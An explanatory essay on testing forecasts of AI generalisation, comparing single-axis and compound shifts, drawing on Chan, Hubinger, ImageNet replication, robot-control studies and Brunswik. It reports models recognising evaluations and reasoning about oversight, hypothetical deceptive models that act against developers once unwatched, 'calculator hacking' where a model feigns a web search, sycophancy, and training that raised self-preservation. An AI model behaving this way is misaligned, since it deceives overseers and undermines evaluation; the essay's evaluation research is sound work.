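# Changing One Condition or Several in Tests of Forecasts About AI Generalisation

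## How forecasts of AI generalisation are tested

Before releasing an AI model, developers run model evaluations, which test what the model can do (such as write working code or give useful advice on building a weapon) and how it tends to behave (such as whether it rates job applicants differently by gender). Deployment, or real use, then brings requests, tools and users that no test included. Generalisation means that behaviour carries over from the tested conditions to the untested ones.

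A prediction evaluation measures how well someone understands a model's generalisation. The forecaster receives the model's results on a set of initial evaluations and must predict its results on a set of test evaluations without running them.

### Why results need not carry over

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, name three weaknesses of the usual pre-release tests. A suite of tests may miss whole kinds of use. People often write or pick the prompts because they tend to cause trouble, so the failure rate on them is a poor estimate of the failure rate in ordinary traffic. And models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which may change what they do. When the team had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into real use and evaluation, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests as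 evaluations, against 5.38% of real conversations. This suggests that the model can tell the difference when asked, but doesn't show that it behaves differently in tests.

The team works at OpenAI and so could check tests against real traffic. It looked at kinds of forbidden content whose frequency in ChatGPT rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one GPT-5-series release to the next. The failure rate on a standard set of tests, built from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, moved in the same direction in 54% of cases. That figure rests on only 13 changes, and half of the misses concern extremist content, where the tests recorded no failures for any of the models and so could not show a rise or a fall. These misses still illustrate the problem, since at one release the real rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 responses while the test rate stayed at zero.

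Seemingly minor features of a test can also affect its results. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave models the same benchmark questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, and measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between the two. Because the formats need different scoring methods, Gringras treats the gap as a measurement effect rather than evidence that the models became safer or less safe. Gringras also varied the scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and supplies its inputs. Under one scaffold, which splits a task into pieces and sends them to separate model calls, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points on a benchmark of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), while Llama 4 gained 18.8 points on the same questions. A forecast of the same effect for both models would have been wrong by at least 17.8 points for at least one of them.

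Deployment also keeps changing. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a plain-language account of the same research, lists product changes, new tools, world events and seasonal shifts as reasons past traffic may not match future traffic. Several of these changes can happen at once. Sheahan's *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026) adds that some failures appear only once a model meets the full range of real use, no matter how long the laboratory has tested it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), a review of the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that results before deployment do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards.

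### Chan's prediction evaluation

Even if tests cannot reproduce deployment, the people who ran them may know what the results imply for other conditions. Alan Chan proposed a six-step procedure for checking whether they do in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024), written for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. His main example is a regulator in a hypothetical licensing regime, where the developer of a high-risk model needs approval before release.

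1. The developer submits the model along with the results of its own evaluations. Working from these, the regulator builds a set of test evaluations, perhaps with more varied inputs but with the same category of task.
2. The regulator puts the developer in a monitored setting where it cannot run the test evaluations on the model.
3. The developer receives a detailed description of the test evaluations.
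4. For each of them, the regulator asks whether the model will succeed, yes or no.
5. The developer answers. Chan mentions scaling laws (regularities that link a model's performance to its size and training) and explanations of the model as possible aids.
6. One of the two parties runs the test evaluations, and the regulator compares the results with the forecast. If the developer does the running, the regulator has to make sure that it does not bend the results towards its own predictions.

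A developer whose yes-or-no answers are right about half the time has done no better than chance, and Chan would count that as evidence that the developer understands poorly how the model generalises. The regulator might then ask for more extensive evaluations or closer monitoring, or delay deployment until the developer does better in a later round. Chan is tentative about these responses and says further research should settle when, if ever, each is appropriate.

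Judging whether a forecast is good is harder, because a model may remain difficult to predict even after extensive study. Chan suggests comparing the developer's forecasts with those of people who know only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. A developer that predicts worse than this group probably does not understand its results very well. Grading forecasts also requires working out which scoring rules reward honesty and whether to penalise underestimating a dangerous capability more than overestimating it. The forecaster must understand the evaluations as well as the model, since results can depend heavily on details of the set-up, as with Gringras's multiple-choice questions.

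The second step matters most, because without it a developer could run the test evaluations in private and submit the results as its forecast. The temptation is greatest when a licence is at stake and probably much weaker when a company runs the exercise for its own benefit. Chan lists further limits an administrator could try placing on the forecaster's knowledge (including how many of the initial results it sees), time, computing power and access to the model. He warns that the limits should not be so strict that nobody could predict even a well-understood model.

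### The objection that one could just run more tests

Chan raises an objection to his own scheme. A developer unsure how its results generalise could run a wider range of evaluations without writing down a forecast. If the model behaves safely in those too, the developer may have good grounds for confidence, even if some individual results were surprising.

He replies in a footnote that real conditions vary too much for anyone to test them all. Ten features with two settings each already make 1,024 combinations, and real situations have many more than ten features. The developer must eventually make a judgement about conditions it has not tested, and a record of forecasts is evidence of how good such judgements are.

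This only partly answers the objection. Wider testing might still improve safety more for the same money, and Chan leaves open how an organisation with a fixed budget should divide it between evaluations and predictions. But a developer that intends to run the extra evaluations anyway can write down its forecasts first at little extra cost. Chan also worries that everybody may predict about equally badly, in which case a regulator could learn almost nothing about a developer from its score. This worry seems harder to answer without data.

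### Hubinger's earlier version, and his doubts

Chan credits Evan Hubinger's *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023) with an earlier discussion of the idea. Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, was worried about models that deceive their testers. Since tests of behaviour might fail against such a model, he wanted to evaluate how well the developer understood what sort of model it had produced and why. One of several existing techniques he considered was "prediction-based evaluation", which would gauge this understanding by how well developers could predict their model's generalisation. He found this attractive because people eventually want to make predictions about generalisation, such as whether a model will turn against its overseers once it has the chance.

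Hubinger nevertheless considered the technique insufficient. When a reader summarising the post equated understanding a model with predicting its behaviour, Hubinger replied in the comments that he definitely did not think the two were the same.

One of his doubts is that skill at predicting a model's behaviour on tasks testers can set up may not extend to the situations that matter most, some of which testers cannot create in advance. A deceptive model, for instance, might wait for a signal that nobody can yet produce. He also thought that a forecaster could succeed without any insight, by training a similar model and watching what it does. In a follow-up comment, he asked that any evaluation of understanding focus on worst cases and not depend on one narrow range of inputs.

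Chan's limits on computing power and on access to the model partly block the shortcut, but they don't address transfer, which depends on how the test evaluations differ from the initial ones. If the two sets are similar, an accurate forecast is weak evidence of how accurate forecasts would be in very different conditions.

Later work has also used prediction to measure understanding, in other forms. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) argues that researchers who study how models work internally should judge their progress partly by whether they can predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Williams and colleagues cite Chan for a similar idea, and they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes in real use. But their method differs considerably from his. They ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from an earlier deployment and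 counted the failures to get their forecasts. The accuracy of such a forecast depends on how closely the simulation matches real use, and the forecaster needs no theory of why the model behaves as it does.

### How the two sets of evaluations can differ

Chan advises choosing how the test evaluations differ from the initial ones by considering the range of conditions the model might face in the world. The test evaluations could contain more diverse inputs. They could include different tools, such as web search, because users may attach their own tools after release. The environment could also respond differently to the model's actions. Even the tasks could differ. For example, if the initial evaluations cover one group of chemical weapons, the test evaluations could cover another.

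He does not say how many of these to change at once. His licensing example varies the inputs and keeps the task category the same, whereas the appeal to real-world conditions seems to be a reason to vary much more. He also sees a case for simple, unrealistic settings, which may give clearer insight into generalisation but be less relevant to any actual use. His example is an experiment in which language models that had learned statements of the form "A is B" tended not to learn "B is A". He lists how to choose the two sets as an open question.

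An *axis* is one respect in which test conditions can differ from the initial conditions, such as the task domain or the available tools. A *single-axis split* changes one axis between the initial and test evaluations, while a *compound shift* changes two or more. A *cell* is one combination of axis settings, such as a new domain with the old tools and wording. *Forecast error* is the forecast success rate minus the observed one, in percentage points, so it is positive when the forecaster expected more successes than the model achieved.

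Researchers who test automated forecasters already have to choose between changing one condition and changing several. *EarlyEval* (2026) concerns programs that predict whether an AI agent, meaning a model inside a scaffold that lets it act over many steps, will complete a task. To test the programs on unfamiliar agents, the researchers held one agent out of the training data at a time. On the benchmark TerminalBench, the remaining data could still contain the agent's model in another scaffold, and its scaffold around another model. The researchers therefore ran two versions of the test, removing every record that shared the agent's model in one and every record that shared its scaffold in the other. Each version guarantees that either the model or the scaffold is new to the forecaster, and removing both kinds of record together would guarantee that both are new.

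### An invented example

In this invented example, an AI agent completes 80% of the tasks in its initial evaluations. The test evaluations can change the task domain (A), the tools (B) and the wording of the instructions (C). Each of these can be old or new, which gives eight combinations. A forecaster who knows the result for the unchanged conditions predicts the success rate for every combination. In the example the true rates are known exactly, whereas a real test with a limited number of tasks would only estimate them.

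| Cell (invented example) | What is new | True success rate (%) | Forecast (%) | Forecast error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| A | Domain | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| B | Tools | 60 | 62 | +2 |
| C | Wording | 75 | 74 | −1 |
| AB | Domain and tools | 30 | 52 | +22 |
| AC | Domain and wording | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| BC | Tools and wording | 55 | 57 | +2 |
| ABC | Domain, tools and wording | 25 | 47 | +22 |

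The designer of a prediction evaluation rarely has the money or time to run every combination of conditions, so they must choose which ones the forecaster will face. They must also decide whether the test evaluations should differ from the initial ones in one condition or in several at once.

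## What a failed forecast shows when one axis changes

In a single-axis split, only one condition changes, so predicting the new success rate amounts to predicting how much the old one will change. If the prediction is badly wrong, the forecaster must have misjudged the effect of changing that condition.

In the invented example, the agent completes 80% of its tasks with the old tools and 60% with the new ones. The forecaster predicted 62%, a drop of 18 points instead of the actual 20. The 2-point error can't come from misjudging the effect of a new domain or new wording, because neither changed.

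A real evaluation measures success rates imperfectly, and its new tasks may be harder than the old ones for reasons unrelated to the axis. If the forecaster starts from the measured initial rate, the error has four parts:

forecast error = (expected change − true change) + (luck in the initial result) − (luck in the test result) + (extra difficulty of the new tasks)

Changes are negative when success falls, so the first part in the example is −18 − (−20) = +2. Only this part concerns the forecaster's understanding of the axis. The argument also assumes that the forecaster read the description of the test evaluations correctly.

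### Chance and the choice of tasks

If an evaluator ran 100 separate tasks in each condition of the invented example, the measured drop from old to new tools would have a 95% margin of error of about 12 points either way. A forecast error of 2 points would then be no evidence against the forecast, and an error of 10 points might still be due to chance. With 1,000 tasks per condition, the margin would shrink to about 4 points.

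Running more tasks does not help if the new ones are systematically harder. In the best-known case, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tried to repeat an evaluation with no shift. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used to compare classifiers for almost a decade. The team drew new photographs from the same source, Flickr, and from a similar period, and had crowd workers check them under closely matching instructions. The classifiers were still 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs. With 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval is at most about one point either way, which is too narrow for chance to explain the drop.

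Researchers had also spent years tuning classifiers against the old test images. If this explained the drop, the newest classifiers should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than the older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues allow that tuning might have contributed about equally to every classifier's drop, but they think it more likely that the new images were harder.

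To test how much image selection mattered, the researchers built three test sets from the same pool of photographs and removed wrongly labelled images by hand. The sets differed in selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who had picked an image as an example of its class. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points when selection frequency matched that of the original images, and by 3.2 points when at least 70% of the workers had picked each image. It rose by 2.1 points with the most frequently picked images. Selection frequency therefore changed average accuracy by about 14 points, even among correctly labelled photographs from the same source.

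According to *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), a later reanalysis, the matching biased the new set because nobody can measure an image's selection frequency exactly. If eight of ten workers picked an image, a larger group might pick it less often. The matching, which was meant to prevent a drop, may therefore have caused some of it.

A prediction evaluation can deal with this through a no-shift control, which repeats the initial evaluation with new tasks but no intended change. The same people should write the test and control tasks, in the same way. Suppose the newly written tasks in the invented example were 5 points harder with either set of tools. The score with the new tools would be 55% instead of 60%, and the forecast error would grow from 2 points to 7. A control with the old tools would score 75% instead of 80%, showing that the extra 5 points of error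 came from the harder tasks.

Subtracting the control works only if harder tasks lower the agent's score as much with the new tools as with the old, which may be false. Reusing the initial tasks avoids this problem for axes such as tools or wording, but a new domain requires new tasks. A designer can also test other models on the new tasks. In the ImageNet experiment, a classifier's new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times its old accuracy, minus 20.2 points. For one classifier with an old accuracy of 78.3%, the formula gives 66.7%, and the observed accuracy was 67.0%. This isn't a real forecast, because the formula was fitted partly to that classifier's results, but it suggests that a designer could use a few other models to estimate how much harder the new items are.

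### Whether only one thing changed

Earlier work on robots found that new kitchen countertops hurt performance more than new distracting objects did. Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, point out that a new countertop can differ in both appearance and height, so nobody could tell which had caused the drop in performance. In a simulator, they varied the table's texture separately from its position, which included its height, and found the two changes about equally hard for the robot.

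On a real robot, they covered the tabletop and the wall behind it with the same patterned paper to compare the two surfaces without changing the pattern. Success fell from 91.7% to 52.8% with new table textures but only to 88.9% with new backgrounds. The unshifted rate comes from about a dozen trials, so the small drop for backgrounds could easily be luck, but the drop for table textures is much harder to explain by chance.

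Whether a bundled change matters depends on the claim being tested. If someone's forecast of performance on new countertops fails, we can conclude that they misjudged new countertops, but not that they misjudged texture in particular. The same problem arises with AI agents, because new tools may come with longer instructions and unfamiliar error messages. When Gringras switched from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, the scoring method changed too. If a forecaster overestimates the harm from one component of a bundle and underestimates the harm from another, the errors can cancel and the forecast can appear correct.

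Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten robot control models under seven types of change in *LIBERO-Plus*. Their "objects layout" axis combined adding distracting objects with moving the object the robot had to handle, and UniVLA fell from 95.2% to 34.3% on it. When the team separated the two changes, UniVLA and four other models lost only a little from the distracting objects and much more when the target moved. A forecaster who blamed the distracting objects for the overall result would have picked the wrong component.

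### A correct forecast for the wrong reason

A successful forecast is harder to interpret than a failed one, because several different beliefs about a model can lead to the same correct number. The models in LIBERO-Plus control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. When Fei and colleagues reworded the instructions, task success rates fell by 25.3 points on average, the second-smallest drop among the seven types of change. They describe the models as largely insensitive to language variation, which seems to understate a loss of that size. But some models lost much less, and on some groups of tasks the rewording made no visible difference.

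The team considered three explanations. The models might understand paraphrases well, match a few keywords, or make little use of the instruction and rely on what the camera shows. To tell these apart, the team first replaced the instruction with a blank. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, one of the stronger models, hardly changed on tasks that involved picking out an object. The team then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as butter instead of alphabet soup. The success rate fell almost to zero, and the robot usually still picked up the original object.

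In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) repeated the blank-instruction test and published exact rates. For each task group, the table shows their OpenVLA-OFT results beside Fei and colleagues' success rates with reworded instructions.

| Task group | Original instruction (%) | Reworded instruction (%) | No instruction (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial | 97.6 | 80.5 | 83.2 |
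| Object | 98.4 | 99.0 | 98.2 |
| Goal | 97.9 | 53.2 | 10.0 |
| Long | 94.5 | 87.0 | 85.0 |

In three of the four groups, rewording the instruction hurt performance about as much as deleting it. The comparison is rough, because Fei and colleagues had removed from the reworded set the tasks that most models solved. Still, a forecaster who predicted no effect on the Object tasks because the model understands paraphrases would have reached the right number from a mistaken belief about the model, and that belief would have led to a large error once the target changed.

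When instructions are removed, Fei and colleagues report a marked drop in performance only on the Long tasks, whereas Fang and colleagues report a collapse on the Goal tasks. The second result seems more plausible because all ten Goal tasks share one scene, so a model without instructions has no information about which task to do and would guess correctly about one time in ten.

A model may not need instructions, even in training, if it can infer the task from the scene. In *LangForce* (2026), a model given no instructions in training or testing succeeded on 44.6% of attempts across 24 kitchen tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with instructions.

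Later work suggests that it is also too simple to say the models ignore language. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) classified 381 runs in which they had changed the instruction or the scene for a model called π0.5. In 69% of them the robot followed a behaviour it had learned in training, and in 27% it did at least approximately what the changed situation required. On the Goal tasks it often carried out a different task that it had learned in training, so the instruction did affect its behaviour, but by triggering a familiar routine.

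*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) supports this with an experiment on the internals of the same model, π0.5. When the researchers moved the target, the arm reached it in 29 of 200 runs. When they also blocked the direct route from the instruction to the movements, the arm reached it 64 times. When they blocked the route that uses the instruction to locate the object in the image, the arm never reached it. So π0.5 can use the instruction to find an object, but a more direct effect of the same words on its movements often overrides this.

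A model can also pass a test by following a cue that happens to coincide with the right answer. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the model Being-H0.5 picked the red object in 95% of cases when it was on top. The model failed when asked for the blue object or the bottom one, and often grasped the upper object regardless of the instruction. If a test had always placed red on top, the model would have appeared able to identify colours.

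A designer can guard against this by adding a test on which the competing reasons imply different results. Chen and colleagues distinguish changes that leave the required action the same, such as a paraphrase, from changes that require a different action, such as a new target. Models that ignore language can do as well as models that understand it on the first kind, but only models that understand it should do well on the second. A forecaster who predicts both results correctly is less likely to be relying on the wrong explanation. Asking forecasters for their reasons before the outcomes are known would also help, though people can give a good reason for a forecast they reached some other way.

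### The result belongs to one baseline

Even a well-controlled test of a single axis measures its effect at only one setting of the others. The invented forecaster is off by at most 2 points when one axis changes, but its forecast is 22 points too high when the domain and the tools change together. It subtracts both expected drops from the initial rate to get 52% (80 − 10 − 18), while the true rate is 30%.

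The single-axis tests were correct. Moving to a new domain lowers success by 10 points with the old tools, but with the new tools it lowers success by 30 points, from 60% to 30%. An equally clean test that started with the new tools and changed only the domain would have found the 30-point drop. A forecaster who carried over the 10-point drop would have predicted 50% there and missed by 20 points. The conclusion that "the forecaster understands the effect of a new domain" is therefore too broad, because the original test supports it only for the old tools and the old wording.

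The baseline includes the model, and even the direction of an effect can depend on which model the test holds fixed. On Gringras's sycophancy questions, the same scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 perform worse and Llama 4 perform better.

### Changing only the model or only the method

The closest existing data on such forecasts come from Hunter, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. A propensity is a behavioural tendency, such as power-seeking, sycophancy or willingness to cooperate. The researchers raised one propensity at a time and measured how the others changed, an effect they call spillover. For example, training a model to claim that it is sentient also made it more inclined to preserve itself.

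The researchers worked with 24 propensities and three models: Qwen3.5-9B, the base version of that model, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They used four methods to raise a propensity: giving the model a system prompt with instructions on how to behave, showing it eight example answers (few-shot prompting), training it on 50 example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and rewarding answers that a judge model scored highly for the propensity (reinforcement learning). Only Qwen3.5-9B received all four. The researchers excluded runs that failed to raise the intended propensity.

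The team then measured how well various sources of information predict the spillover from supervised fine-tuning. It scored the forecasts by rank correlation, where 1 means the forecast puts the effects in exactly the right order and 0 means its order is unrelated to the right one.

| Basis of the forecast | What differs from the fine-tuning run | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on other models | The model | 0.71 |
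| System prompt on the same model | The method | 0.58 |
| Average of fine-tuning runs for other propensities ("drift") | The propensity raised | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, best versions | Forecaster sees no outcomes | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | No propensity targeted | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in humans | Evidence from people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | Forecaster sees no outcomes | 0.24 |

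In the first row, only the model changes. The correlation of 0.71 means that the pattern of side effects carries over fairly well between models when the training method stays the same. How well it carries over depends on the method, as the corresponding figures are 0.83 for system prompts, 0.63 for reinforcement learning and 0.54 for few-shot prompting. In the second row, only the method changes, and the lower correlation suggests that prompting a model into a trait and training it into the same trait have partly different side effects. Testing a cheap system prompt before an expensive training run therefore gives useful information, but a training run on a different model would give more.

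The drift result makes the second row less impressive. Hunter and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved models in characteristic ways whatever the target. Qwen3.5-9B, for instance, tended to move back towards its base version. A forecast that averages the runs for other propensities scores 0.58, the same as one that uses a system prompt for the right propensity. Some of the agreement between models may also come from these general effects of training.

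Claude Opus 5.5 had a harder task than the predictors above it in the table because it had the questions, prompts and scoring rules, but none of the measured spillover. Its low score therefore shows how little it could work out from those materials alone. We can't infer from that score how well it would do if it also had results from other models.

Theories borrowed from human psychology also failed in some cases. Claude used correlations between human traits to predict that cooperation training would make models more agreeable and less willing to help with harmful requests. Instead, the models became less agreeable and more willing to help with those requests.

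Neither axis changes only one condition. Nemotron went through its training examples three times and the Qwen models once, because one pass had no measurable effect on Nemotron. Two of the three models are also closely related, which probably makes it easier to predict one from the other. On the method axis, the fine-tuned models all learned a given trait from the same example answers, while the system prompt used none of them. This could matter because a separate experiment by the team found that a model trained on another model's answers tends to take on that model's other traits, though how much varied greatly with the source model. The advantage of 0.71 over 0.58 may therefore reflect shared training answers as well as a shared method.

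A no-shift control is also missing. The team ran each condition once, so nobody knows how closely a second fine-tuning run with the same model, method and propensity would match the first. A forecast from other models that reached a correlation of 0.71 would be close to the best possible if two such runs correlated at 0.75, but would leave much unexplained if they correlated at 0.95.

Hunter and colleagues name no predictor in their text or tables that differs from its target in both model and method. Their experiments would allow one, for example by using system prompts on Nemotron to forecast fine-tuning on Qwen3.5-9B. The single-axis figures barely constrain how well such a forecast would do. Suppose that prompting and fine-tuning correlate at 0.58 on one model, and that fine-tuning on this model correlates at 0.71 with fine-tuning on another, over the same pairs of propensities. The correlation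 between prompting on the first model and fine-tuning on the second must lie within 0.57 of 0.41, the product of the two figures. It could therefore be anything from slightly negative (−0.16) to almost perfect (0.99).

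## What is gained and lost when several axes change at once

If results on single axes leave the combined result so uncertain, a designer who cares about the combination has to test it directly. Deployment usually changes several conditions together. For example, if a developer connects a model to spreadsheet software, accountants may start to use it and bring financial tasks phrased in their professional shorthand. The users, tasks, tools and wording all change for the same reason. Users also adapt to a system once they have it, and *The Statistical Compass* (2026) points out that the model then influences the data people collect about it.

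### Changes that come together

An evaluator who varies each condition independently can test combinations of conditions in the wrong proportions, even if each condition is as common in the test as in real use. In the invented example, suppose half of all requests come from a new domain and half involve new tools, while the wording stays the same. The success rate depends on how often the two changes occur together.

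| Mix of requests (invented example) | True success rate (%) | Forecast (%) | Forecast error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half unchanged, half with new domain and new tools | 55 | 66 | +11 |
| A quarter each: unchanged, new domain, new tools, both | 60 | 66 | +6 |
| Half with new domain only, half with new tools only | 65 | 66 | +1 |

The forecast is 66% in every row because the forecaster expects the two drops to add together. If real traffic looks like the first row and the evaluator tests the mix in the second, the evaluator will measure only about half of the real error. Half of the test tasks come from combinations that never occur in that traffic, and tasks that use the new tools in the new domain make up a quarter of the test but half of the traffic. If real traffic looks like the third row, the forecaster's 22-point error on those tasks does no harm because they never occur.

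### Sampling situations as they occur

Egon Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, made a similar criticism of laboratory psychology. He summarised the classical method as varying one condition while holding every other relevant condition constant, doing the same for the next, and adding up the effects. In the invented example, this method gives a wrong prediction even with perfect measurements. The true drops from changing each condition alone are 10, 20 and 5 points, so adding them predicts a success rate of 45% when all three conditions are new, but the true rate is 25%.

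He also objected that experimental control destroys correlations that exist outside the laboratory. In one of his own experiments, people judged soldiers' personalities from photographs. The soldiers all wore the same clothes and held the same posture, which removed any link between how a man dresses and what he is like. People may well use that link in everyday life, so the results could misrepresent how well they normally judge others.

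Brunswik did not think it was enough to change several conditions at once if the experimenter still chose the combinations. A factorial design tests every combination of the chosen settings equally often, which removes the correlations between the conditions. Some combinations may also be impossible or absurd. In an experiment on drawings of faces, he and a colleague varied the forehead, the mouth, the nose and the distance between the eyes. The full set would have had 243 faces, but they left out 54 because two of the nine noses looked too grotesque.

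In his alternative, *representative design*, the experimenter samples situations from the environment to which the results should apply and leaves their natural correlations intact. For a study of size perception published in 1944, an experimenter interrupted a student at random moments in her daily routine. The student estimated the size of whatever she was attending to, and the experimenter then measured it. The 93 situations analysed included sizes ranging over about five powers of ten. He conceded, in a passage quoted by the psychologists Hoffrage and Hertwig, that the sample might not represent life perfectly, but he was confident that it was more varied than any laboratory design could be.

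Brunswik also complained that psychologists sampled people carefully but hardly sampled situations. In one study he cites, 274 judges estimated intelligence from photographs of only 12 children. Having so many judges makes the average rating of those 12 faces precise, but it is still a poor guide to how well people judge other faces. AI evaluations can have the same weakness. A thousand tasks that all use one set of tools give a precise success rate for that set, but they are a sample of one for any claim about tools in general.

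### The case for controlled experiments

Defenders of controlled experiments can reply that holding a condition constant rules it out as a cause of any change in the results, which a sample of natural situations doesn't do. Brunswik accepts that this is the chief advantage of control, and he proposes to separate the conditions statistically afterwards. But no statistical method can separate two conditions that always change together. If the new tools in the invented example appear only in the new domain, records of real use cannot show which of the two causes the failures. If the two are strongly but not perfectly correlated, few cases will have one without the other, so the sample has to be much larger.

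His experiment with the drawn faces also supports the defenders. If the effects of the settings simply added up, the face combining the settings that had each made faces look most intelligent should have ranked first for intelligence, but it ranked 25th out of 189. The face combining the least energetic settings should have ranked last for energy, but it ranked near the middle. He could discover that the effects didn't add up because he had drawn nearly every combination of settings. A sample of real faces might have contained neither of these two.

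Natural correlations can also change. If a later release gives the new tools to every user, the old traffic will no longer represent the new traffic, but separate results for each cell would still be useful. Brunswik himself thought that fully representative experiments would require larger projects than psychology had ever seen, and he expected hybrids of the two approaches to become more common.

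### Forecasts compared with real deployment

AI developers have an advantage over Brunswik because they can replay records of real use. For their simulation, Williams and colleagues drew user messages at random from past ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to that message and replaced only the next reply. This preserved the natural combinations of topic, wording and conversation history. Automated graders then counted misbehaviour in the simulated replies and, after the release, in real ones. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. It leaves out business customers, developers who use the API, and conversations with attached files.

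When the real frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it rose or fell in 84% of cases. These correct predictions included 12 of the 13 changes on which the standard tests did little better than chance.

Predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of release and kind of misbehaviour. A forecaster could score well on this measure just by knowing which kinds are common, because some are always far more common than others. A harder test is to beat the assumption that rates will stay the same as in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this assumption on 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, though its average score was slightly worse. It came closer to the real rate on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the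 9 whose rates changed less. An evaluator cannot use the simulation only where it helps, because nobody knows before release which rates will change that much.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

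Williams and colleagues also repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users, topics and product features had all changed since then. The average forecast based on WildChat was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts still correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with about 50% for guessing.

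These results are encouraging for forecasts across several simultaneous changes, but the changes were fairly modest. The main forecasts were from one release to a later one in the same series and product. The team warns against treating the results as evidence about a sudden large change in what models can do.

### Success under one shift and failure under another

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that copes with one unfamiliar test set will cope with others. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They took seven models from the OPT and OLMo2 families, with between 2.7 and 32 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each on a small number of examples from one of two datasets, SNLI or MNLI. They then tested it on new examples from that dataset and on seven other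 datasets.

The table shows the largest model of each family after training on 128 SNLI examples. The figures are averages over three training runs, and guessing would give 50%.

| Test set | OPT 30B (%) | OLMo2 32B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI (same source as training) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 |
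| WNLI | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

Someone who had tested only on SciTail would have concluded that OPT generalises better than OLMo2, because it leads there by 16 points, but OLMo2 leads by 20 points on PAWS. OPT's excellent result on MNLI would also have been a poor predictor of its result on PAWS, where it did no better than guessing.

The main analysis follows each model during training. Scores on different test sets tend to rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, the researchers predicted each score on an unfamiliar test set from the model's score on familiar data at the same moment, and kept the remainder:

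remainder = score on the unfamiliar test set − score expected from familiar data

They then measured the correlation between the remainders for each pair of unfamiliar test sets. This partial correlation is positive if models that do surprisingly well on one set also tend to do surprisingly well on the other.

The correlations between test sets followed no general pattern. Some pairs had a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations did not consistently strengthen in larger models, and the choice of training dataset made little difference.

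Part of this may be noise, since OPT stayed close to 50% on several test sets and the remainders there probably reflect chance more than ability. The models are also much weaker than current ones, the experiment covers only one kind of task, and correlations within a training run need not match those between finished models. Still, the accuracy table alone is a good reason to distrust a claim about generalisation that rests on one shift. It doesn't show which axis caused the failures, because the datasets differ in several ways. For example, HANS tests whether models rely on superficial cues, while annotators wrote ANLI in rounds to keep fooling the models of the time.

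### Situations outside every sample

Boglioni and colleagues could run their models on the other test sets, but Hubinger's doubt about prediction-based evaluation concerns situations that nobody can test in advance. He gives the example of a deceptive model that predicts web text extremely well because doing so serves a hidden goal. A forecaster who knows a lot about web text could predict this model accurately without learning anything about its goal. The forecasts would fail once the model recognised a real opportunity to act against its developers.

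In Hubinger's example, it seems doubtful that even forecasting the probability of each next word would require knowledge of the model's internal workings, since the forecaster can get that precision by studying the text that the model imitates. His example assumes an extremely capable model, but the same reasoning applies to weaker ones. Changing many axes at once helps only if one of the combinations includes the condition that the model responds to.

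Realistic samples have an advantage here, because they contain fewer signs of a test. Williams and colleagues found reasoning about the oversight process in 62% to 76% of GPT-5.2's responses in two groups of alignment tests, and in 0.12% of real conversations. The rate in simulated deployment was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one. This similarity should make it harder for a model to behave well only when tested, but a replay of past conversations cannot include an opportunity that has never arisen.

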